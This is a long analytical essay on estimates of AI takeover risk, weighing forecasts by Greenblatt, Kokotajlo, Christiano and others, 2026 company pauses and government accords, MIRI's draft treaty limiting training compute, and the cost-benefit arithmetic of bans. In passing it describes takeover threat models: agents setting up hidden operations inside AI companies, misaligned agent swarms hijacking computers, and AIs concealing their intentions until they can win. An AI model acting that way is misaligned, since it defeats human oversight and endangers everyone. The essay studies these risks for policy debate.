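| Let agents discover that other agents are breaking the rules | They join in or keep quiet | They tell a human |
| Forecast the next model's failures from those of earlier models | Serious failures keep surprising the forecasters | The forecasts hold for several generations |

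The forecasting experiment, which Chen and colleagues propose as a safety tool, most directly tests the central disagreement. The pessimists' main claim is that lessons from weaker systems will stop applying at some point. Repeated success at predicting the next generation's failures would make that claim less plausible but wouldn't refute it, because the change might come only when an AI could win.

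At the end of August 2026, Cotra wrote that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it going. Companies could test this by having agents attempt it in a sealed copy of their systems. If the agents kept failing well after February 2027, Cotra's path to a takeover would look slower. If they succeeded, a year with no sign of such an operation in the real systems would be much less reassuring.

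## How much do risk estimates change with political action?

The most direct way to test the premise is to compare the same person's risk estimates with and without political action. Few researchers have published both, and most who have were already worried about AI. Three of them put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in two if governments stay passive or companies race ahead. These estimates leave it unclear whether a takeover is likely without major political change, and they give less support to the claim that humanity is likely to die.

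### Five levels of political will

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five possible futures with less and less political will, meaning the cost and delay that governments and companies will accept to reduce the risk. Each has its own plan and its own estimate of the risk of AI takeover:

| Plan | Who acts | Time gained for safety work | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
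| A | Governments cooperate closely and keep AI development slow and controlled | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government secures a lead and uses it for safety | 1–3 years | 13% |
| C | The leading AI company spends its lead over rivals on safety | 2–9 months | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a mostly unconcerned company gets some computing power | Little or none | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | None to speak of | 75% |

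Only Plans A and B need governments to act. Even in Plan A, somebody eventually builds very powerful AI, so neither plan is the permanent halt that some campaigners want.

An overall estimate also needs a probability for each future. Charbel-Raphaël, who has criticised the plans on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site, gives a table with weights of 5%, 10%, 25%, 45% and 15%. It doesn't say whether he or Greenblatt chose them. They produce this total:

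**0.05 × 7% + 0.10 × 13% + 0.25 × 20% + 0.45 × 45% + 0.15 × 75% ≈ 38%**

The three plans other than A and B have a combined weight of 85% and contribute 36.5 of the 38 points of risk. Dividing 36.5 by 0.85 gives a 43% risk without political change (p0). The same method gives 11% for Plans A and B together (p1), and their combined weight gives a 15% chance of political change (q). Government action would remove about three quarters of the risk, but it is so unlikely that including it lowers the overall estimate by only five points.

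On these numbers the premise is false, though not by much. The 43% is also the risk of takeover rather than death. If half of all takeovers killed most of humanity, the risk of mass death by this route would be about 21%. But the figures leave out disasters that don't involve a misaligned AI seizing power. Charbel-Raphaël, who worries more about those, puts the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy at about 40%, and the chance of scheming AIs taking over directly at about 10%.

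Rescaling the other three plans assumes that, if governments did nothing, the missing 15% of futures would be spread across those plans in proportion to their probabilities. The risk would be 39.5% if all those futures became Plan C instead, and 48% if they all became Plan E.

The definition of major political change matters more. Plan C mainly involves a company acting voluntarily. But according to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of later notes by Greenblatt and a co-author, the plan also covers a US government that regulates AI companies as strictly as it can without losing to China. If all of Plan C counts as political change, only D and E remain, and their combined risk is 52.5%. If only Plan A counts, p0 is 40%.

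Greenblatt and his co-author also sound more pessimistic about Plan C in these notes than the 20% suggests. They write that misaligned takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome", though they warn that the notes are a very rough draft. The most likely of several outcomes can have a probability well below 50%. But if the risk in Plan C were 50% and nothing else changed, the risk without government action would rise from 43% to 52%. The 45% risk in Plan D would then be hard to defend, because Plan D involves less effort than Plan C.

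In Greenblatt's original estimates, most of the reduction in risk comes without government action. Moving from Plan E to Plan C lowers the risk by 55 percentage points, and moving from C to A lowers it by another 13. Greenblatt therefore advises people to work mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. Someone who thinks humanity is likely to die without major political change could reply that competition will stop companies from carrying out Plan C voluntarily, and that a law may be the only way to make them do it.

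### Can one country buy time?

Plan B works only if the United States can slow down without being overtaken. Charbel-Raphaël objected that China might catch up while American companies worked on safety research. Greenblatt replied briefly, mentioning sabotage of Chinese AI companies. Charbel-Raphaël then asked Anthropic's model Claude to redo the estimate, and Claude raised the estimated risk under Plan B from 13% to about 27%, with a range of 15–45%.

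A chatbot's answer to a critic's question is weak evidence for any particular number, but the objection is serious. If the 27% were right, the average risk with government action would rise from 11% to 20%, while the overall risk would rise by less than two points. So a sceptic about Plan B has good reason to doubt that American action alone would help much, but little reason to change their p(doom). The same problem affects Plan C, because a company can use its lead for safety work only if it has one.

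Whether a company has a lead can depend on its security. Paul Christiano thinks that if a company built very powerful AI and then delayed using it, someone might well steal the system or the methods behind it. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. A thief with those methods could keep developing AI while the company paused. Christiano thinks improving security would take months, possibly six to twelve, so if a government waited for clear danger before ordering a pause, it might be too late for the pause to work.

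### Ten more years

According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt is also one of the people behind a much longer version of Plan A. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group, which also published *AI 2027*, presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

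Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project about the plan. The plan's authors give a 5–20% chance that something like it will happen. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. He thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions.

Kokotajlo therefore comes close to accepting the premise. If "more likely than not" means at least 50%, and the plan has a 20% chance of happening, his overall risk estimate is at least 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 50%, or 43%. With a 5% chance, it is at least 48%. These calculations treat AIs turning on people as total catastrophe, but an AI could turn on people and lose, or win and leave many of them alive.

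Kokotajlo's 15% is about twice Greenblatt's 7% for Plan A. The figures may cover different outcomes, since a total catastrophe could include a permanent dictatorship as well as a takeover by AI. Both expect a substantial risk to remain even after one of the most ambitious agreements anyone has proposed. Kokotajlo compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but considers the alternatives worse.

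The delay is supposed to help because alignment research needs more time than a race allows. Kokotajlo expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and may need to restart training with a different design. Like Yudkowsky, he fears failures that stay hidden until it is too late. A safe AI may also take longer to train than an unsafe one.

He thinks a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment. He hopes people would first build trustworthy AIs about as good as human researchers, then run a billion of them at a hundred times human speed, which might plausibly solve the problem in a few years. In the scenario, governments allow for this by pausing AI in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of top human experts, and they can extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

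An agreement could also make things worse if it collapsed. The world would have kept building chips during the delay, so companies that resumed racing might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. The dangerous period would then pass even faster. To prevent this, Kokotajlo wants the parties to respond to a breakdown by destroying the data centres built since the deal. A failed agreement without that safeguard could leave the risk above p0.

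MIRI expects political action to change the risk more than Greenblatt or Kokotajlo does. Bensinger and colleagues write that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert the extinction they otherwise expect. But they think today's methods are hopeless, so on their view a ten-year delay would save people only if understanding of alignment improved greatly in that time, or if governments kept extending the delay.

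### Christiano's estimates

In November 2026 Christiano gave several risk estimates that news reports tended to conflate. He said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI. When Patel asked him for the risk of AIs taking over within the next year, he gave a rough order of magnitude, saying it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said the figure would be significantly higher than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them down much, so the 10% seems to be an overall estimate that allows for some precautions.

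Christiano gave a longer forecast in a lecture in Toronto the week before the interview came out. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives the condition as AI labs failing to take proactive steps. In both versions, the estimate is for a future in which nobody slows AI development.

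That condition differs from the absence of major political change, because the pause in algorithm work that Christiano wants wouldn't need a new law. He admits that few people share his view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. His risk estimate without political change should therefore be somewhat lower than his estimate at full speed, unless he sees no chance of a voluntary slowdown.

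Suppose there were a 25% chance that companies slowed down by themselves, and that this cut the three-year risk from 50% to 25%. The risk without political change would then be 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 25%, or about 44%. A takeover could also happen after those three years. If futures without a takeover by then still had a 15% risk of one later, the total would reach 52%. The 25% chance, the halved risk and the later risk are invented, but starting from Christiano's 50%, small changes in such assumptions can move the risk without political change above or below one half.

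He hopes the risk is below 50% because he hopes governments will stop or sharply slow AI development, but he says that even then it "remains exceptionally high". He gives no number for that case, so readers can't calculate how much he expects government action to reduce the risk.

Christiano was again more cautious in predicting deaths than in predicting takeover. He said it was "reasonably likely many people would die" during a takeover or soon afterwards, but according to the subtitle of Wells' article, he said AI will probably kill most people.

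Wells may have been relying on Christiano's more striking remark that, for most people in the audience, an AI accident was the most likely cause of death. The most likely cause can still be less than 50% likely. If someone had a 30% chance of dying because of AI, 25% from heart disease, 25% from cancer and 20% from other causes, AI would be the most likely cause, but they would still have a 70% chance of dying from something other than AI.

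### Four ways to survive

Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Christiano mostly discuss slowing AI down. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, consider a ban too, as one of four ways in which humanity might survive:

- Scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
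- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to destroy humanity.

The three philosophers compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, each of which has holes. They calculate the risk in much the same way as the blogger who listed five means of escape, by multiplying the chances of failure:

**risk = chance of no barrier × chance of no ban × chance of hostile goals × chance that detection or shutdown fails**

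Cappelen and colleagues calculate the result for several imaginary people. The last column of this table adds a further step, setting the chance of a ban to zero and leaving the other numbers alone:

| Imaginary person | Scientific barrier | Ban | Benign goals | Detection and shutdown | Risk | Risk without a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% | 12.5% |
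| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% | 27% |
| Ban fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% | 68% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% | 73% |

Ruling out a ban doubles the moderate optimist's risk estimate but leaves it far below 50%. The pessimist already expects disaster and has little hope of a ban, so ruling one out changes their estimate by only seven percentage points. Only the ban fan's conclusion depends on politics. Their overall risk estimate is below 50%, but they should accept the premise because their main hope is a ban, and without one their estimate is 68%.

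Cappelen and colleagues don't endorse any of these imaginary people's estimates. They conclude only that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They reject the strong optimist's estimate of one in ten thousand, which comes from giving each form of protection a 90% chance. Even someone who gives a barrier or a ban an 80% chance of saving humanity, they argue, must accept a 20% chance of facing extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5%, that person must be at least 75% confident that benign goals or reliable shutdown would then be enough. The paper therefore supports taking the danger seriously, but it doesn't establish that humanity is likely to die from AI without major political change.

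Its figures also cover a much longer period than the other estimates, because Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive AI for a few thousand years. If detection and shutdown had a one in a thousand chance of failing disastrously each year, the total risk would be 63% after a thousand years. A ban would also have to last for millennia. Their definition of destruction, however, is narrower than takeover. It includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's power to make meaningful choices, but not a future in which AIs govern and people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

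The four protections can also interfere with one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody is frightened enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Suppose better safety tools raise the moderate optimist's chance of reliable detection and shutdown from 50% to 60%. If the lack of accidents also lowers the chance of a ban from 50% to 37.5%, the overall risk stays the same. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people who hope for a ban should use accidents to win support for one.

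In a published reply, *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred accept the case for a ban but doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come. They add that companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, while a very large one might come too late. If misaligned AIs hide their intentions until they can win, there may be no accident that helps bring about a ban.

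Sterri and Skjelbred would rather build support on anger about job losses. They argue that rapid automation could unite workers across borders behind a ban, so supporters of a ban might have reason to let automation happen quickly. They concede that mass unemployment could instead bring authoritarian governments to power or increase the risk of war, either of which would make international agreement harder. Dangerous AI might also arrive before companies had automated enough jobs to cause a revolt. They answer that investors will stop paying for AI research unless they see profitable products along the way. They give no probabilities of their own, so we can't tell from their reply how much their strategy would lower the risk.

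One of their footnotes does affect the calculation. A temporary ban could still help by giving researchers time to work on alignment and oversight. In the original model, a ban that governments lift after twenty years counts as a failure, just as if they had never passed one. The moderate optimist's 50% chances for benign goals and for reliable shutdown could therefore be averages over futures with and without a long pause. If both fell to 40% with no pause, the risk without political action would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 18%, rather than 12.5%.

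## Are governments and companies already changing course, and could a ban work?

In the second half of 2026, leading AI companies paused training, held back a model and began letting outside evaluators in, while the United States and China agreed to exchange views on the risks. Nearly all of this was voluntary, and none of it comes close to an international ban. MIRI's researchers have drafted a ban that could probably stop large-scale training done openly, if the United States and China both wanted it to. Secret projects and better algorithms would be much harder to stop, and each year of delay makes stopping them harder.

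### What companies have done

OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. In August, Axios reported a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company reported that it now runs frontier training without live internet access. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

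These decisions delayed OpenAI and probably cost it money, so they are better evidence of restraint than a promise would be. But the company could reverse them at any time, and they were short. OpenAI's second pause lasted eleven days, whereas the leading company in Greenblatt's Plan C spends two to nine months of its lead on safety. OpenAI had also been slow to react. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the New York Times revealed that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

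Dario Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI has begun to speed up AI research, and the attack on Hugging Face showed how a swarm of misaligned agents can behave. He worries that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could hijack computers across the entire internet.

His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though such an agreement might need government help to be legal. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

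Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports pacing AI development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great and he believes safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, but nobody outside the company could hold it to that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

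The second essay also outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development. The law would bind every leading American developer, but it is still only a proposal. Evaluators have started work at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI is also allowing "at least some form" of them.

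Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be regulating itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A company in the lead has an interest in everyone else slowing down. That's a good reason to want somebody other than Anthropic to set the pace, even if Amodei is right about the danger.

### What governments have done

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because President Trump has ordered the federal government to use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The one-page document sets out four levels of checks for companies to accept, including reviews by outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech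 Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu notes that it refers vaguely to future laws, which leaves room for tougher rules.

The administration doesn't seem eager to use that room. At the signing, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, but creating it doesn't oblige companies to do anything. In November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

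A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. This would be major political change by almost any definition. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". But it was unlikely to pass Congress when its sponsors unveiled it, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

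The bill's ban would also cover less capable AI than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, treats AI as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which most researchers would call AGI.

China's leaders sound more worried than Trump does. At the Washington summit in September, President Xi Jinping said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In November China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation, and the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Unlike the essay, the legislation may eventually bind Chinese companies.

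At the same summit the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which match almost word for word, except that the Americans wrote "SI" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Neither statement limits what anyone may build. Still, these are roughly the first steps in the staged ban that MIRI's researchers propose, which starts with confidence-building and transparency.

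The baseline is therefore changing, but mostly because companies are voluntarily restraining themselves. Their restraint may lower p0, the risk without major political change, since it is happening without such change. It gives much less reason to think an international ban is likely.

### What MIRI's agreement would prohibit

Scher and colleagues have written a full draft treaty. Every party would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how close to that point developers can safely go, so the parties would also give up work that moves materially towards it.

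The main limits apply to the amount of computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Operations used to train a new model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval in advance, monitoring, and only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Further training of an existing model would have a lower limit of 10²³ operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times as many as the draft would allow for a new model. People could keep using the models they already had, and the draft would make exceptions for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

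To enforce the limits, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Together they can perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the time they would need to reach the upper limit is:

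**10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶ per second) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years**

That assumes perfect efficiency. At half efficiency it would take four years, which is too slow for most cheats. But the same chips could reach 10²² operations in one or two weeks, so counting chips wouldn't reveal every run that needs approval.

Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. Most come from Taiwan, which isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues hope for a similar arrangement for chips. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips to check whether they were running old models or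 training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this monitoring.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each had a veto. Each would also use its own satellites and spies, so neither would have to trust the other's reports. Export controls would keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from states that stayed out. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, the parties could impose sanctions and then do whatever else it took to disrupt the project.

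The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include years of demonstrated success in alignment research and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

### Would states join, and would they cheat?

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and that the United States would be giving up its lead in AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think states would join once they understood the danger. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that no government would race to build something it expected to kill its own people. They add that a state that still wanted to try would face a coalition of great powers that saw the attempt as a threat to their own survival.

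This reply is convincing about leaders who share the authors' confidence. But the authors concede that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%, so a leader who trusted the typical researcher might be tempted to go ahead.

A state that put the risk at 10% might sincerely want everyone to stop, but it would worry about being the only one that did. If it thought a rival was cheating, it might prefer to cheat too. Fear alone wouldn't hold the agreement together, so the agreement would depend heavily on inspectors being able to show each side that the other was complying.

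Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding a conventional project, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. They might miss chips that a state had hidden before the agreement began. Scher and colleagues think large secret facilities probably didn't exist when they wrote, but that governments might build some as they came to see what superintelligence could do for them. They accept that leaders could come to suspect a secret project and have to choose between living with that risk and leaving the agreement so they could build superintelligence themselves.

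A party could also break the agreement openly. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, a state that expelled the inspectors could quickly start a large training run. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them would force a violator to spend perhaps a decade or more rebuilding, giving other states plenty of time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version because it is more politically feasible and lets people keep using today's AI.

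### Better algorithms could defeat limits on chips

The computing needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold each year because researchers keep finding better methods. If that continued during a ban, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations at the start would need a hundred times fewer after a little over four years (3⁴·² ≈ 100), and anyone could then train it without approval. After ten years it would need almost 60,000 times fewer, and inspectors would have to worry about ordinary home computers.

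Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer design behind modern language models cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. An approach unlike today's might need far fewer chips.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban some research as well. They recognise that this is controversial and "normally a bad idea", but without it the limits on chips would gradually stop working. They think a ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. Governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and watch for signs that someone was using a new method.

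We find this the weakest part of the plan. A small team can work on algorithms without a warehouse full of chips. The plan also assumes the people who can do the research are few enough to keep track of. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that, across the industry, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. If AIs can do the research, interviewing people will reveal less of it.

Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem. Their draft limits training and mostly leaves people free to run existing models, so they warn that governments have to act before anyone trains an AI that can automate much of AI research. Once such an AI exists, governments would also have to control how people use AI, which would be far more invasive. They believed their proposal would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but they based it on 2025 technology, so a government that adopted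 it now would probably need stricter rules.

### War and concentrated power

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcing a ban might require military force, and even war if the other side escalated. To avoid miscalculation, they want governments to make it very clear in advance when they would use force. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for this sort of enforcement.

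But Iran had no nuclear weapons. Attacking a data centre in Russia would carry a much greater risk of escalation, and the two states running the agreement could hardly bomb each other's data centres safely. For the most powerful countries, the ban would have to depend on self-interest and pressure short of war. The parties could also attack because of bad intelligence. The draft includes a process for settling disputes, which should prevent some unnecessary attacks, but it would help less if leaders believed they had only days to act.

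The agreement might also strengthen authoritarian governments, since it would put chips in supervised facilities and track researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that racing is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence, which would give them unrivalled economic and military power. To limit abuse of the agreement, they would define the authorities' powers narrowly and have several countries oversee them.

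That answer should appeal most to people who are optimistic about alignment. Anyone who accepts MIRI's technical argument expects a superintelligence to kill its owners along with everyone else, and so sees a choice between some risk of tyranny and near-certain death. Someone who thinks alignment will probably work, but distrusts the companies, has to weigh concentrating power in companies against concentrating it in governments. The agreement at least leaves time to design safeguards, although the governments designing them would also hold the new powers.

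### Can a halt come too early?

Amodei thinks the six-month pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in sophisticated ways, so studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

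If Amodei is right, a halt in 2023 would have used up political will and taught researchers little. Companies might then have resumed the race just as governments were losing patience with restrictions. But the same argument makes a halt more attractive now, because researchers finally have something useful to study. Amodei opposes a halt for other reasons, especially his fear that authoritarian states would get ahead. A ban that China also obeyed would partly address that fear.

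Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a government that waits for the ideal moment may miss it, and chips spread in the meantime. They propose starting with less demanding measures and tightening them as support grows, so governments wouldn't have to use all their political will at once. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt that it would be enough. A long agreement can end early if alignment turns out to be easy, whereas extending a short one would mean persuading every government again.

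A halt would also restrict the research it was meant to make time for. Researchers could study existing models, but they couldn't train new ones above the limit to see whether their methods worked on stronger systems. Yudkowsky expects stronger systems to behave differently, so years of success with existing models wouldn't resolve his main worry.

### The nuclear comparison

The closest model for the agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and which 191 states have joined. It shows that rivals can accept inspections of a technology they consider vital to their security. It also helps that AI chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and only a few facilities can produce them.

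But the treaty has survived failures that would wreck a ban on superintelligence. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, left and built its own. Four new nuclear powers in more than half a century is a respectable record for arms control, but if a single superintelligence would kill everyone, a ban could not allow even one. Yudkowsky and Soares rightly observe that North Korea has never used its weapons, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. But North Korea's success in getting the bomb is the more relevant precedent, because a country can own a bomb for decades without setting it off, while Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building a superintelligence is itself the fatal step.

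The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let five states keep weapons they already had. MIRI's agreement would forbid everyone, including its two leading members, from building something that nobody has yet. This is fairer, and states may find it easier to forgo a weapon they have never owned. The international ban on lasers designed to blind people is a small precedent. But many people expect superintelligence to cure diseases and make people rich, benefits that blinding lasers never offered.

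Nuclear inspectors have also had much longer to improve their methods than AI inspectors would, because uranium doesn't become three times easier to enrich every year. Diplomats have had longer too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years after the first atomic bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START arms-reduction treaty in 1991. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, as Kokotajlo thinks likely, talks at that pace would finish far too late. If that happens in 2040, Erdil's median date, the talks could finish in time, provided they started soon.

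## How does the size of the risk bear on which actions are worth taking?

Even a ban that worked perfectly would have costs. It would delay new medicines and restrict what people may build, and enforcing it might start a war. The usual test in cost-benefit analysis is that a policy is worth having when:

**fall in risk × loss avoided > cost of the policy**

A person's p(doom) matters to this test only insofar as it affects how much a policy would reduce the risk. A policy that leaves the risk unchanged is worth nothing, however high the risk is. But because the risk is that everyone dies, even a small reduction can be worth a great deal.

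### What a small risk can justify

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the country gave up nearly 4% of its annual output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

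Money might not buy much safety, so Jones makes fairly cautious assumptions: a 1% chance of extinction in about ten years, at most half of it avoidable, with a whole year's national income needed to remove half of the avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is still to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade. The figure is 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. Four times the risk justifies less than three times the spending, because each further dollar buys less safety and is harder to spare.

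Jones then ran ten million simulations with varying assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Under Jones's main assumptions, spending is not worthwhile if the ten-year risk is below about 0.25%. The median superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction covers the whole period to 2100 rather than ten years, so that forecaster could consistently oppose any such spending.

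These sums count only people who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes from nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

### Where people at 5% and 50% part

Suppose one person puts the risk of everyone dying from AI at 5% and another puts it at 50%, and both think a certain policy would halve it. The policy would then lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points on the first person's estimate and by 25 on the second's. If it requires only money and a few months' delay, both should support it.

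They part when the policy itself costs lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.75% of humanity each year. If a safe superintelligence would have ended disease and ageing at once, each year of delay costs that many lives. Enforcement could also lead to a nuclear war, which for this example kills half of humanity. Each row of costs below shows the most that the policy could justify if it had no other cost:

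| | Risk of 5% | Risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in risk if the policy halves it | 2.5 points | 25 points |
| Longest delay worth accepting | About 3 years | About 33 years |
| Highest chance of nuclear war worth accepting | 5% | 50% |

The numbers are crude, and anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone now alive would accept greater sacrifices to prevent it. But they show why a low estimate of the risk can support safety laws, audits and even a short pause, while a decades-long ban that states impose by force needs a higher estimate or a different view of what is at stake. Coercion is harder to include in the table because people disagree about how many lives a given loss of freedom is worth.

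### Growth against survival

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk would be worth running for a much richer world. Jones first considers an AI that raises incomes by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's welfare, society should run the AI for 40 years. Incomes would rise 55-fold, with a one in three chance that everyone died in that time. If the annual risk were 2%, society should switch the AI off immediately.

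The answer changes sharply if the value of extra income falls faster as people get richer. Economists often assume it falls fast enough that doubling today's income adds as much welfare as going from that doubled income to infinite wealth. Under that assumption, society should run the 1% AI for only four and a half years and accept a total risk of 4%.

In a second model, people face the whole extinction risk at once, when they adopt the AI. If they survive, incomes grow by 10% a year instead of 2%. The AI may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking:

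| How fast extra income loses its value | Faster growth only | Faster growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (each doubling of income adds about the same welfare) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% |

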